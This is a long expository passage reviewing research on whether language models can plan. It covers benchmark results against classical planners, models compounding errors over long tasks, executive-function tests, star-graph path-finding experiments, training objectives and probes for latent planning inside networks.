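The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati is the best-known defender of this view. His group designed PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. Many of the problems come from Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time and can only pick up the top block of a stack. *LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks*, a 2024 paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, describes frameworks in which a large language model (LLM) suggests plans and a separate, reliable program checks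 them.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) summarises the case against the models. Sceptics argued that language models produced fluent plans by matching patterns in text, without working out what each action would lead to, and that neither writing out their reasoning nor further training changed this. Researchers also disguised the problems by replacing words such as "block" and "stack" with random strings. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, because the rules stay the same, but some early models could not solve a single disguised problem. They seemed to rely on the familiar words. Yet the problems were small, as the Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench have no more than five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

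*Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* (Loconte, Orrù and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in Italian, using tests that clinicians use to detect frontal lobe problems. The tasks included spotting absurd sentences, guessing the height of a traffic light and explaining why characters in a story behave as they do. GPT-4 was within the normal human range on everything except planning. It scored 8 points out of 36 on a written version of the Tower of London, below the first percentile for healthy people.

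The patients with frontal pole damage were generally normal on a tower task but planned a trip badly, which is roughly the opposite of GPT-4's problem. This weakens the apparent resemblance between GPT-4 and the patients who reason well but cannot organise their lives.

The models lost most of their points by making moves that broke the rules, so it is also doubtful that GPT-4 failed because it couldn't look ahead. People taking the test can see the balls, but the models had to keep track of them in text. GPT-4 correctly answered five questions about the positions of the balls in one arrangement, but updating an arrangement after every move is harder than describing it once. Loconte and colleagues think the models lacked a process that checks each move against the rules. They cite a system made of several language models with different roles, which did better than a single model on Tower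 of Hanoi problems. When its designers removed the part that checked proposed moves, the system made more illegal moves.

The results also seemed to support the scaling claim. GPT-4 performed normally on several tests that GPT-3.5 had failed, including those on absurd sentences and story characters, but it scored only one point higher on planning.

### Fresh problems and disguised names

Newer models do far better. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models 360 planning problems, 45 from each of eight domains in the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each problem lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the possible actions with their conditions and effects. For example, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and the cities are connected, and afterwards it is in London. Any valid plan counted as a solution, however long.

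The researchers generated new problems so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. They used a program called VAL to check each plan and counted any plan with an illegal step as a failure. The models had no tools, so they could not write and run a planning program. The problems were much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps.

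For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran DecStar, Scorpion Maidu and LAMA, three *classical planners*, which are programs that search systematically through possible sequences of actions. Each had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per problem. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had both won tracks of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common baseline.

| Model or planner | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved with disguised names |
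|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of problems. It did better in four of the eight domains and worse in the rest, and most of its advantage came from two domains whose plans repeat the same few actions. Someone who knew which of the three classical planners was best in each domain could have used them to solve 253 problems. The classical planners typically need only seconds on one processor, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. But which program came first hardly matters to the sceptics' claim that language models could not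 plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were disguised, though it wrote much more reasoning to solve the disguised versions. The drop may have been small partly because the model regularly recognised four of the domains from their structure. In its written reasoning, for instance, it noticed that a puzzle about a grid and things to push must be Sokoban, and it could then have used what it had learned about Sokoban in training. However, it never named the other four domains, and in those it still solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 undisguised ones. Memory of familiar puzzles can't explain much of its success in those four domains, unless it recognised them without mentioning it.

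When meaningless words replaced the meaningful ones, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer, so these models depended more on the meaning of the words. They may still have been planning when the words were meaningful, since people would probably also find it harder to plan a delivery if the truck were called "xq7" and driving were called "blorf".

Finding a valid plan does not always require much looking ahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works, and it never requires comparing where different moves would lead. Finding the shortest plan would be a better test of looking ahead, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at that task.

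Even so, the results are strong evidence against the scaling claim about plan formation. Three successive versions of OpenAI's models solved 0, 20 and 205 problems, and Corrêa and colleagues think the last jump is probably due to training on problems that require reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were hardly better than smaller ones at working through the possible states of a small world. The leading models can solve hard planning problems even if they still have that weakness. But all these problems came with a complete list of facts and permitted actions, which the architect with the right frontal tumour did not have when he tried to redesign a laboratory.

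### Long tower puzzles

In 2025, researchers disputed what it means when a model solves short puzzles but fails at longer ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models solved short tower puzzles but failed once the puzzles were long enough. The researchers concluded that such models give only an illusion of thinking.

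The Tower of Hanoi gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. The shortest solution takes 31 moves with five discs, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with 15, but the same simple procedure works for any number of discs. The solver moves the smallest disc one peg along on every other move, always in the same direction, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. Someone who knows this procedure has no more planning to do with 15 discs than with five, but has about a thousand times as many chances to make a mistake.

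Critics objected that some of the solutions were longer than the models could write. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for 15 discs takes over 300,000 tokens. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, was limited to 65,536 reasoning tokens in the planning tests. Critics also found that some of the puzzles in the study had no solution, so a model would have failed them however well it reasoned.

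These objections don't cover puzzles that had a solution short enough to write down. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain the failures on those puzzles differently. They point out that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong. If so, the models had the right plan but made a mistake in carrying it out.

### How small errors add up

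Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on the next, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times. To find how many steps H the model can complete with a success rate s, set pᴴ equal to s and take logarithms:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long.

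The calculation doesn't involve looking ahead, so both models could have the same perfect plan. The weaker model would still do well on tasks of 20 steps and badly on tasks of 200, which could look like a short planning horizon. Failure on long tasks is therefore weak evidence of poor planning unless we also know how often the model makes a mistake on a single step.

Real systems can notice and repair their mistakes. If the model with 99% accuracy fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the model too can survive about 693 steps. Similarly, a person who makes more mistakes than a machine may still get further through a long task by fixing more of them. But the formula is too optimistic if one mistake makes the next more likely.

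### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. It keeps a running total that starts at zero. On each turn it gets a word, looks up that word's number and adds it to the total. If "table" is worth 14 and "river" is worth −30, the correct answers after those two words are 14 and −16. The model is given the plan as a series of words and all the knowledge it needs in the list, so any errors are in execution.

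The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But by the 15th turn, even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Under the formula above, a constant accuracy of about 95% per step would produce about this result.

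Larger models stayed accurate for longer, and the gains didn't seem to shrink as size increased. This is a little surprising, because adding two-digit numbers shouldn't require an extra ten billion parameters. Larger networks may be more accurate because they do the same calculation in several places at once, so that errors cancel out. But when Sinha and colleagues imitated this by having a smaller model answer many times and taking the most common answer, the model improved only slightly.

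These results are nearly the opposite of the scaling claim. Most of the models were about equally good at single steps, and larger models did better mainly on longer runs.

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This might have happened because they had more text to read, or because their own earlier mistakes influenced them. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave a model a rewritten history of 99 turns, in which either all the answers were correct or a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100.

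Both explanations were partly right. With a completely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, though models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Even the largest models did worse as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it comes from next-token prediction, since a model that has learned to continue a text in the same style will continue a text full of wrong answers with more wrong answers.

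Greater size did not fix this weakness in execution, but reasoning did. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Perhaps this training directs a model toward the right answer more than toward a likely continuation. Deleting the models' reasoning after each turn may also have helped, because they then worked out every step afresh. An ordinary model also did better when it could see only the last few turns. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing was less effective, because the checking used up space and introduced new mistakes.

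Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models could manage more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with over a trillion. With reasoning, the leading models of 2025 differed enormously:

| Model | Steps completed | Accuracy per step that would produce this |
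|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column is calculated from the formula, which assumes that the models never corrected a mistake. It shows that a tiny difference in reliability could separate GPT-5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro but solved only 27% more problems in the planning tests. The two measures aren't on the same scale, so this only hints that models can differ greatly in execution and much less in plan formation.

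A network could in principle learn to add a long list of numbers all at once instead of step by step, so a future model might pass this test without becoming better at long tasks. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of small matrices (tables of numbers), where each step depends more strictly on the one before. None of the models could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but they again did much better with it.

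The task is a narrow test of execution. The model has to keep track of a total, but each turn's message contains the next step. The patients who failed the Six Elements Test had no such cue, and a model that can add up 2,000 numbers might fail without one too. The task also includes no unexpected events or choices between actions.

There is some evidence that self-conditioning also affects more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, and estimated that the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because identifying the mistaken step in a run often requires judgement.

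### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If long tasks fail because of accidental slips, the same model should fail in different ways each time it tries. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose an AI system should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it chooses 23 on each of four attempts, its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. If it chooses 17, 23, 17 and 23, its average is 20, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9. The total error, which is the bias squared plus the variance, is 9 in both cases. The study defines *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

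The name comes from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess" theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, making them harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. This matters for the fear of rogue AI because a system with a large bias would consistently pursue the wrong aim, while a system with a large variance would fail in ways more like industrial accidents.

The researchers found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer, even after they controlled for task difficulty. This was true of multiple-choice questions, programming tasks for agents and safety tests. They also found that larger reasoning budgets made errors less incoherent. These findings are compatible because a model may reason for unusually long when it has become confused, yet still benefit from a larger budget in general. Combining several attempts also reduced incoherence, as expected,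 because the average of four independent attempts has a quarter of the variance of one attempt and the same bias.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as models improve. Suppose one model has an error of 9, of which 3 is variance, and its successor has an error of 1, of which 0.9 is variance. Incoherence has risen from 33% to 90%, but the successor is more accurate and more consistent. This result therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning makes models worse at long tasks.

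A model's incoherence may be high because it forms a different plan on each attempt, or because it forms the same good plan but makes an error at a different point each time. To tell these apart, researchers would have to supply the plan, as Sinha and colleagues did, and measure how much of the variance remains.

### Inhibition and switching

Several recent studies have tested language models on other executive functions that planning may depend on. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. These models were already well behind the best ones when the study appeared.

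On most tests of working memory, the models matched or beat people. They could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. Repeating digits backwards was harder for the models. Their accuracy with 15 digits ranged from 0% to 83%, but people can usually reverse only about five.

The models did much worse on the flanker task, a test of inhibition in which the test-taker must respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore the others. In the row "B B C B B", for example, C might call for one key and B for another. People get 93–96% of such conflicting rows right, and the models got 40–60%. Reasoning almost removed the problem. The smallest Llama model got 47% right without reasoning, and a version trained to reason got 91%. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 64% to 98.5% with reasoning.

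Card sorting, where the rule can be to match cards by number, colour or shape, was harder. Healthy adults sort about 77% of cards correctly, while the six models sorted between 12% and 32% correctly when given similar instructions. Explicit advice, such as trying a different rule after a mistake, helped some models, but the best result was 52%.

de Langis and colleagues take these scores as a sign of poor cognitive flexibility. However, anyone who picked one of the three rules at random for each card would get about 33%, so most of the models may never have learned a rule in the first place. Their errors point the same way. About half of healthy people's errors come from sticking to the old rule after it has changed, but only a small share of the models' errors did. A test can't show much about switching between rules if the test-taker has no rule to switch from. And in the patient studies,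 low fluid intelligence was enough to explain poor card sorting, so these models may simply be bad at working out rules from examples.

Reasoning helped less on card sorting than on the flanker task. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, reached 53% with advice. A small Llama model trained to reason did no better than the ordinary version. The models often invented cards or reasoned until they ran out of space. But both have only eight billion parameters, and the study did not test any leading reasoning model on card sorting.

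In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, work later published in *PNAS Nexus*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported that leading models failed the Stroop task as the list of words grew longer. The models received a picture of colour words in mismatched ink and had to name the ink colours. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, a EurekAlert! news release about the study, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held steady up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives even lower figures for the longest lists. He also reports that the models were almost perfect when rows of the letter X replaced the words, so they could evidently see the colours and keep their place in the list.

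TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* notes that the main experiments used outdated models, but EurekAlert! reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. These results are the best evidence that a weakness of this kind persisted in the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, which did so well at adding up numbers.

One of the failures resembles goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but still don't follow it. Given a picture of ten words and no instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the Stroop task and set out to match words with colours, but got three of the ten wrong.

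The length of the list seems to matter more than the conflict between word and colour. In *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*, Zhang, Qiu and Zhao gave GPT-4o tests that presented one item at a time. It made no errors on a test of responding to some signals and holding back on others, while people often responded when they shouldn't have. It also slowed down less than people did when switching between two number tasks. Self-conditioning might explain why long lists are so much harder. Once a model has read out a few words instead of naming their colours, its own answer contains examples of the wrong task, and it may imitate them. Researchers could test this by supplying the first 20 answers, either all correct or partly wrong, and seeing how the model continues.

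Patel gave Dolan a different explanation, that the networks have no mechanism by which a goal can firmly suppress a competing response, and can only make that response somewhat less likely. Models tend to get everything right when they write and run a program to identify the colours, but Patel thinks this avoids the test, much as a person could cheat by blurring their vision so that they can't read the words. He expects that language models could cope with longer lists with more training.

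Patel's restriction makes sense for testing whether the network itself can hold back a response. But someone who wants to know whether an AI system can carry out a long plan has no reason to exclude programs or written reasoning, just as we consider a person able to do the shopping even if they need a list.

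## What training on next-token prediction can teach about planning

The leading language models now solve hard planning problems, although their training begins with next-token prediction. Several critics thought next-token prediction could never produce a planner. Whether they were wrong depends partly on what they meant by "next-token prediction".

### Three meanings of next-token prediction

"Next-token prediction" can refer to:

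- the *training objective* of predicting each token of existing text;
- *generation*, in which a model writes its own text one token at a time;
- the *computation inside the network*, a single pass through its layers that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics often confuse the training objective with generation.

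Generating text one token at a time doesn't rule out any kind of plan. Suppose that a planner faced with a problem p writes plans with steps r₁ to rₙ. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(r_1,\ldots,r_n \mid p)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(r_i \mid p, r_1,\ldots,r_{i-1})$$

A predictor that gets every factor on the right-hand side correct will therefore write the same plans as the planner, with the same frequencies. In the three-city problem, the only valid itinerary starts in Reykjavik, so the correct probability of "Reykjavik" as the first city is 1. To calculate this, a network has to take account of the friend in Bucharest, who matters only at the end of the trip, even though it is choosing only the next word.

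But the chain rule guarantees only that the right probabilities exist. A network may be unable to calculate them in one pass, or it may never learn to during training.

### Newport's and LeCun's objections

In 2024, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that language models will never truly plan, no matter how large they become or how intensely developers train them. In one of his examples, researchers gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 106. Changing the 4 to a 6 adds the required 14, but GPT-4 got it wrong. The researchers also asked for a poem whose last line was its first line reversed. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense backwards. Newport thinks both tasks require simulating the future, and that a network cannot do this because information goes through its layers only once,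 with no way to go back and explore another possibility.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar objection in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one if the answers are equally long. He would prefer a system that searches for a good answer in an abstract form before putting it into words. He also argued that errors accumulate, since any token can take an answer off course and the chance of staying on course falls exponentially with length.

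A model does a fixed amount of computation in a single pass, but generation is a loop, as one reader commented on Newport's post, so the model can reread what it has written and revise it. It could solve the equation by trying 5 in place of the 4, getting 99, and then trying 6. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a ten-token answer also does about 1,000 times as much computation as one that answers immediately. In the planning tests with disguised names, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent longer on harder versions of a problem.

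Written reasoning also lets a model correct its mistakes, which weakens the argument about errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the exponential formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Suppose instead that a model goes off course with probability e at each step and, once off course, gets back with probability c. In the long run, it is on course for this share of the time:

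$$\frac{c}{c+e}$$

If e is 0.01 and c is 0.1, this is 91%, however long the answer. Without recovery, the chance of still being on course after 1,000 steps would be about 0.004%. Miranda proposes testing which calculation better describes models that work with an automatic checker, but reports no results yet. Which one fits better probably depends on the task, because a model can replace a faulty line in a proof but cannot unsend an email.

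Bachmann and Nagarajan add that accumulating errors are a problem in executing a plan, because a model that is nearly always right about the next step has already learned a good plan. A program that detects mistakes and backtracks might then be enough to recover that plan from the model. They worried more that training might fail to teach the plan at all.

### A path through a star

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this with a path-finding puzzle. Several arms of equal length lead outwards from a central point, and the model has to give the path from the centre to the end of one arm. For example, point 17 might be the centre of a star with two arms:

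- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63
- 17 → 5 → 90 → 21

The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start (17) and the goal (21). The right answer is 17, 5, 90, 21. The only decision is whether to go from 17 to 42 or to 5. Someone starting at 17 may have to explore both arms, but working backwards from 21 is easy, because only one connection leads into 21 and only one leads into 90.

In ordinary training, called *teacher forcing*, the network predicts each token of the correct answer from all the correct tokens before it. When it predicts 90, it can already see 17 and 5, so it can look for the connection that starts at 5 and copy the number at the other end. It can get 21 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

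A network can't predict 5 by copying, because two connections start at 17. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) explains that the network has to find the goal, work out which arm the goal is on, and trace that arm back to the centre before it writes any tokens.

The later points could have helped the network learn to do this, since each is one step of the way back. But once the network can copy them, it predicts them correctly and has nothing more to learn from them. It then has to learn the whole method from the first point, where getting only part of the method right doesn't improve its prediction. Suppose the method takes five steps and the network could learn any of ten operations for each. There are 100,000 combinations, and if one wrong operation leads to an unrelated point, only one of them works. Training improves a network gradually,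 so it has no obvious way to find that combination. This calculation may exaggerate the difficulty, because all the steps in this puzzle are the same operation. As Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge, a network already inclined to repeat one operation would have far fewer combinations to try.

The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Two were transformers, the usual kind of network for language models. One of these was small and trained from scratch, and the other was GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text. The third network, Mamba, has a different design. On new graphs, all three did no better than choosing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied the first point of a random arm, the networks followed that arm to its end over 95% of the time, even if it led to the wrong place. The exception was the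 graph with 20 arms, where the networks trained from scratch couldn't fit the training data.

The researchers then tried two changes. In reversed training, the answer runs from the goal to the centre, so there is only one possible next point at every step. *Teacherless training* keeps the original order but replaces the correct earlier tokens with meaningless placeholders, so the network has to work out the whole path from the graph. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, with the centre included in the number of points per path:

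| Arms | Points per path | Chance | Ordinary training | Reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

When teacherless training worked, GPT-2 Large's accuracy rose first on the later points of the path, which suggests that it learned the path backwards. But the task was often too hard to learn this way. Of the networks trained from scratch, only the small transformer succeeded, and only on the easiest graph.

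The reversed networks also learned by next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so this objective does not always prevent a network from learning to solve the puzzle. It fails when the answer is not reversed because the first token is the hardest and each later one is easy to copy. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to the training objective, since a transformer can learn the solution with a different objective. A model that writes its working before its answer can turn the puzzle into the easy version.

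It is unclear how often ordinary text causes the same problem. Addition is a mild example, because the first digit of a sum depends on carries from the later ones. A small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and from fewer still when the answer started with the last digit. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained only on novels would write arbitrary plot twists. An author has to think of the explanation before writing the twist, but a network can learn to predict the explanation from the clues already on the page. They did not test this, nor did they show that the very large models of the time failed even at the star puzzle.

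### How far a model can look ahead without writing

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested much larger models on the same puzzle. The models had to name the first point on the correct arm without writing any reasoning first. The researchers trained most of them on one arm length at a time. They counted a length as solved if a model did detectably better than chance for at least one of the five numbers of arms tested.

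A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to solve graphs whose arms had three points beyond the centre. This result is compatible with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues contrast the two. The shortest arms in the earlier experiment had four points beyond the centre, and the new transformer also failed at that length.

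GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached five steps after training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt, and might have gone further with training, which OpenAI does not offer for that model. GPT-4o is far larger and more generally capable than the tiny transformer, but it looked only two steps further ahead. This is good evidence for the scaling claim, but only as it applies to looking ahead within a single pass.

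Much of the difficulty seems to be in discovering the method. Large models trained on arms of six, seven or eight points never did better than guessing, but models trained on arms of five points had some success on these longer arms. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers looked at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of short and long problems.

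Letting models write before they answer makes a much bigger difference. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards before answering, the models solved arms of 20 points, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 training updates. So a limit on what a model can work out silently is weak evidence of how far ahead it can plan when it is free to write.

### Training objectives that look further ahead

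Other researchers have tried to solve the star puzzle by changing the training objective. In *multi-token prediction*, a network predicts several upcoming tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that this works on star graphs where ordinary training fails, including a small one with two arms. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on a graph with five arms of length five. The only objective that gave perfect accuracy there also trained the network to predict the order of upcoming tokens.

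*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict both the next token and its own next internal state, and reports close to 100% accuracy on every star graph tested. In another comparison in the paper, several objectives that train networks to predict multiple tokens ahead made them worse at predicting the very next token.

A *masked diffusion model* starts with blanks and can fill them in any order, so it can work out the points nearest the goal first. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), such models were almost perfect on a graph with five arms, while a left-to-right model did no better than guessing. In some training runs, however, the models never learned to work backward. The star puzzle was also designed so that ordinary training would fail, so success on it is weak evidence that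 these objectives would make a large model better at planning in general.

### Preparing for later tokens

Next-token training optimizes a network for more than predicting the immediate next token. When a transformer processes a token, it stores intermediate results that it can use at later positions. Training adjusts how it computes these results to improve the later predictions too.

Other researchers had found that these stored results often contain information about tokens several places ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the network prepares for later tokens by computing something that doesn't help it predict the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps it predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too.

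To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues trained some networks *myopically*, meaning that errors on later tokens could not change the computation at earlier ones. Such a network can still use earlier results, but it cannot learn to prepare them for later use. The difference between its performance and a normal network's shows how much preparation helps.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation was essential. The network read a series of random numbers and usually had to repeat the latest one. Occasionally, it had to apply a complicated function to each of the ten previous numbers and add up the results. This is easy if the network has already calculated one value at each position, but hard if it has to calculate all ten at once. Even when the sum came up only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the values would never be needed, the normal network calculated them in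 advance. Its error was 0.10, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

The difference was much smaller for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and measured their prediction loss, where lower is better:

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

The myopic network got 94% of the benefit that the normal network got from seeing earlier text. The remaining difference of 0.12 means the normal network gave the right token about 13% more probability on a typical prediction. So breadcrumbs explain most of the useful information in this small model, and pre-caching explains a little.

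Pre-caching mattered more in larger networks. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They suggest that larger models plan ahead in a way that small ones cannot. However, all the Pythia models had already been trained normally, so some of the gap may come from having to unlearn that training. The text sequences were also only 64 tokens long.

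Storing a useful value is not yet planning, because the network doesn't have to compare possible actions. But a network would need this kind of preparation to, for example, choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. The sum task and the star puzzle suggest that next-token training teaches preparation when the network can't predict later tokens well without it. This was the case in the sum task. In the star puzzle, each correct point revealed the next one, so the network could predict later points well without preparing for them.

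### What rewards for whole answers change

Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model has written itself, so the model has to continue from its own mistakes instead of from a correct beginning supplied by someone else. This may be why the Qwen3 models trained to reason were not prone to self-conditioning.

A reward for the whole answer wouldn't make the star puzzle much easier on its own, though. A model that answers immediately would pick an arm at random and only occasionally get a reward, while ordinary training had already shown it the right first point every time. The reward is more useful if the model can write before it answers, because training then reinforces the kinds of writing that lead to correct answers.

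*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simple example of this. The model receives a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to give their product. It first learns from a mixture of long answers, which show the working, and short ones, which give only the result. Its short answers are then no better than guesses, so half are wrong. Suppose 10 out of every 100 answers it writes are long, and these are always right. If the researchers train it only on its correct answers, it learns from 10 long answers for every 45 short ones, and the share of long answers rises from 10% to 18%. The ratio of long to short answers doubles with every round, so after four rounds most answers are long.

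Each round in this example trains the model by next-token prediction on a selection of its own successful answers. The model still writes one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each, but it learns to write more of what helps it succeed.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the prediction of ordinary text. The model writes out its reasoning before it predicts each token and receives a reward if the prediction is right. The target is the same as in ordinary training, but the model can do far more computation before each prediction.

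The choice of reward also matters. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model learns to write paths between points in a 100-point network and is rewarded either for the outcome or for individual steps. Step rewards give the model more feedback to learn from, but a model might earn them by looking only one step ahead, as the Minecraft system perhaps did.

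GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 in the planning tests is the best sign that reinforcement learning improves planning in practice. But OpenAI may have changed many other things between the two models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also depends on occasional success, because a model that never writes a working plan is never rewarded for one. Such failure is more likely when a plan has many steps. Developers can start with short problems and gradually make them longer, much as mixing short and long problems helped small transformers look further ahead. This is harder for projects that take months, because each attempt takes so long to score.

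## Experiments that look inside networks for plans

When a language model completes a rhyming couplet, it may select the rhyme before it starts the second line, or it may write most of the line and select a rhyming word only at the end. The finished couplet could be the same either way, so researchers have to examine the network's activity while it writes, then change that activity and see what effect the change has.

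### How to tell a plan from improvisation

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) calls these two strategies planning and *improvisation*. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for *latent planning*, which is planning that a model does not write down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (*forward planning*), and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that prepare for the later one (*backward planning*). For example, a model plans the ending of "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" if a representation of "accountant" is active before the article, makes the model choose "an" instead of "a", and leads it to write "accountant".

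Earlier studies often used a weaker test. They trained a *probe*, a small statistical model that tries to predict a later word from the network's current activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the word. But as Hanna and Ameisen point out, a probe could also predict the future output of a model that counts in twos (0, 2, 4, 6), which takes no planning.

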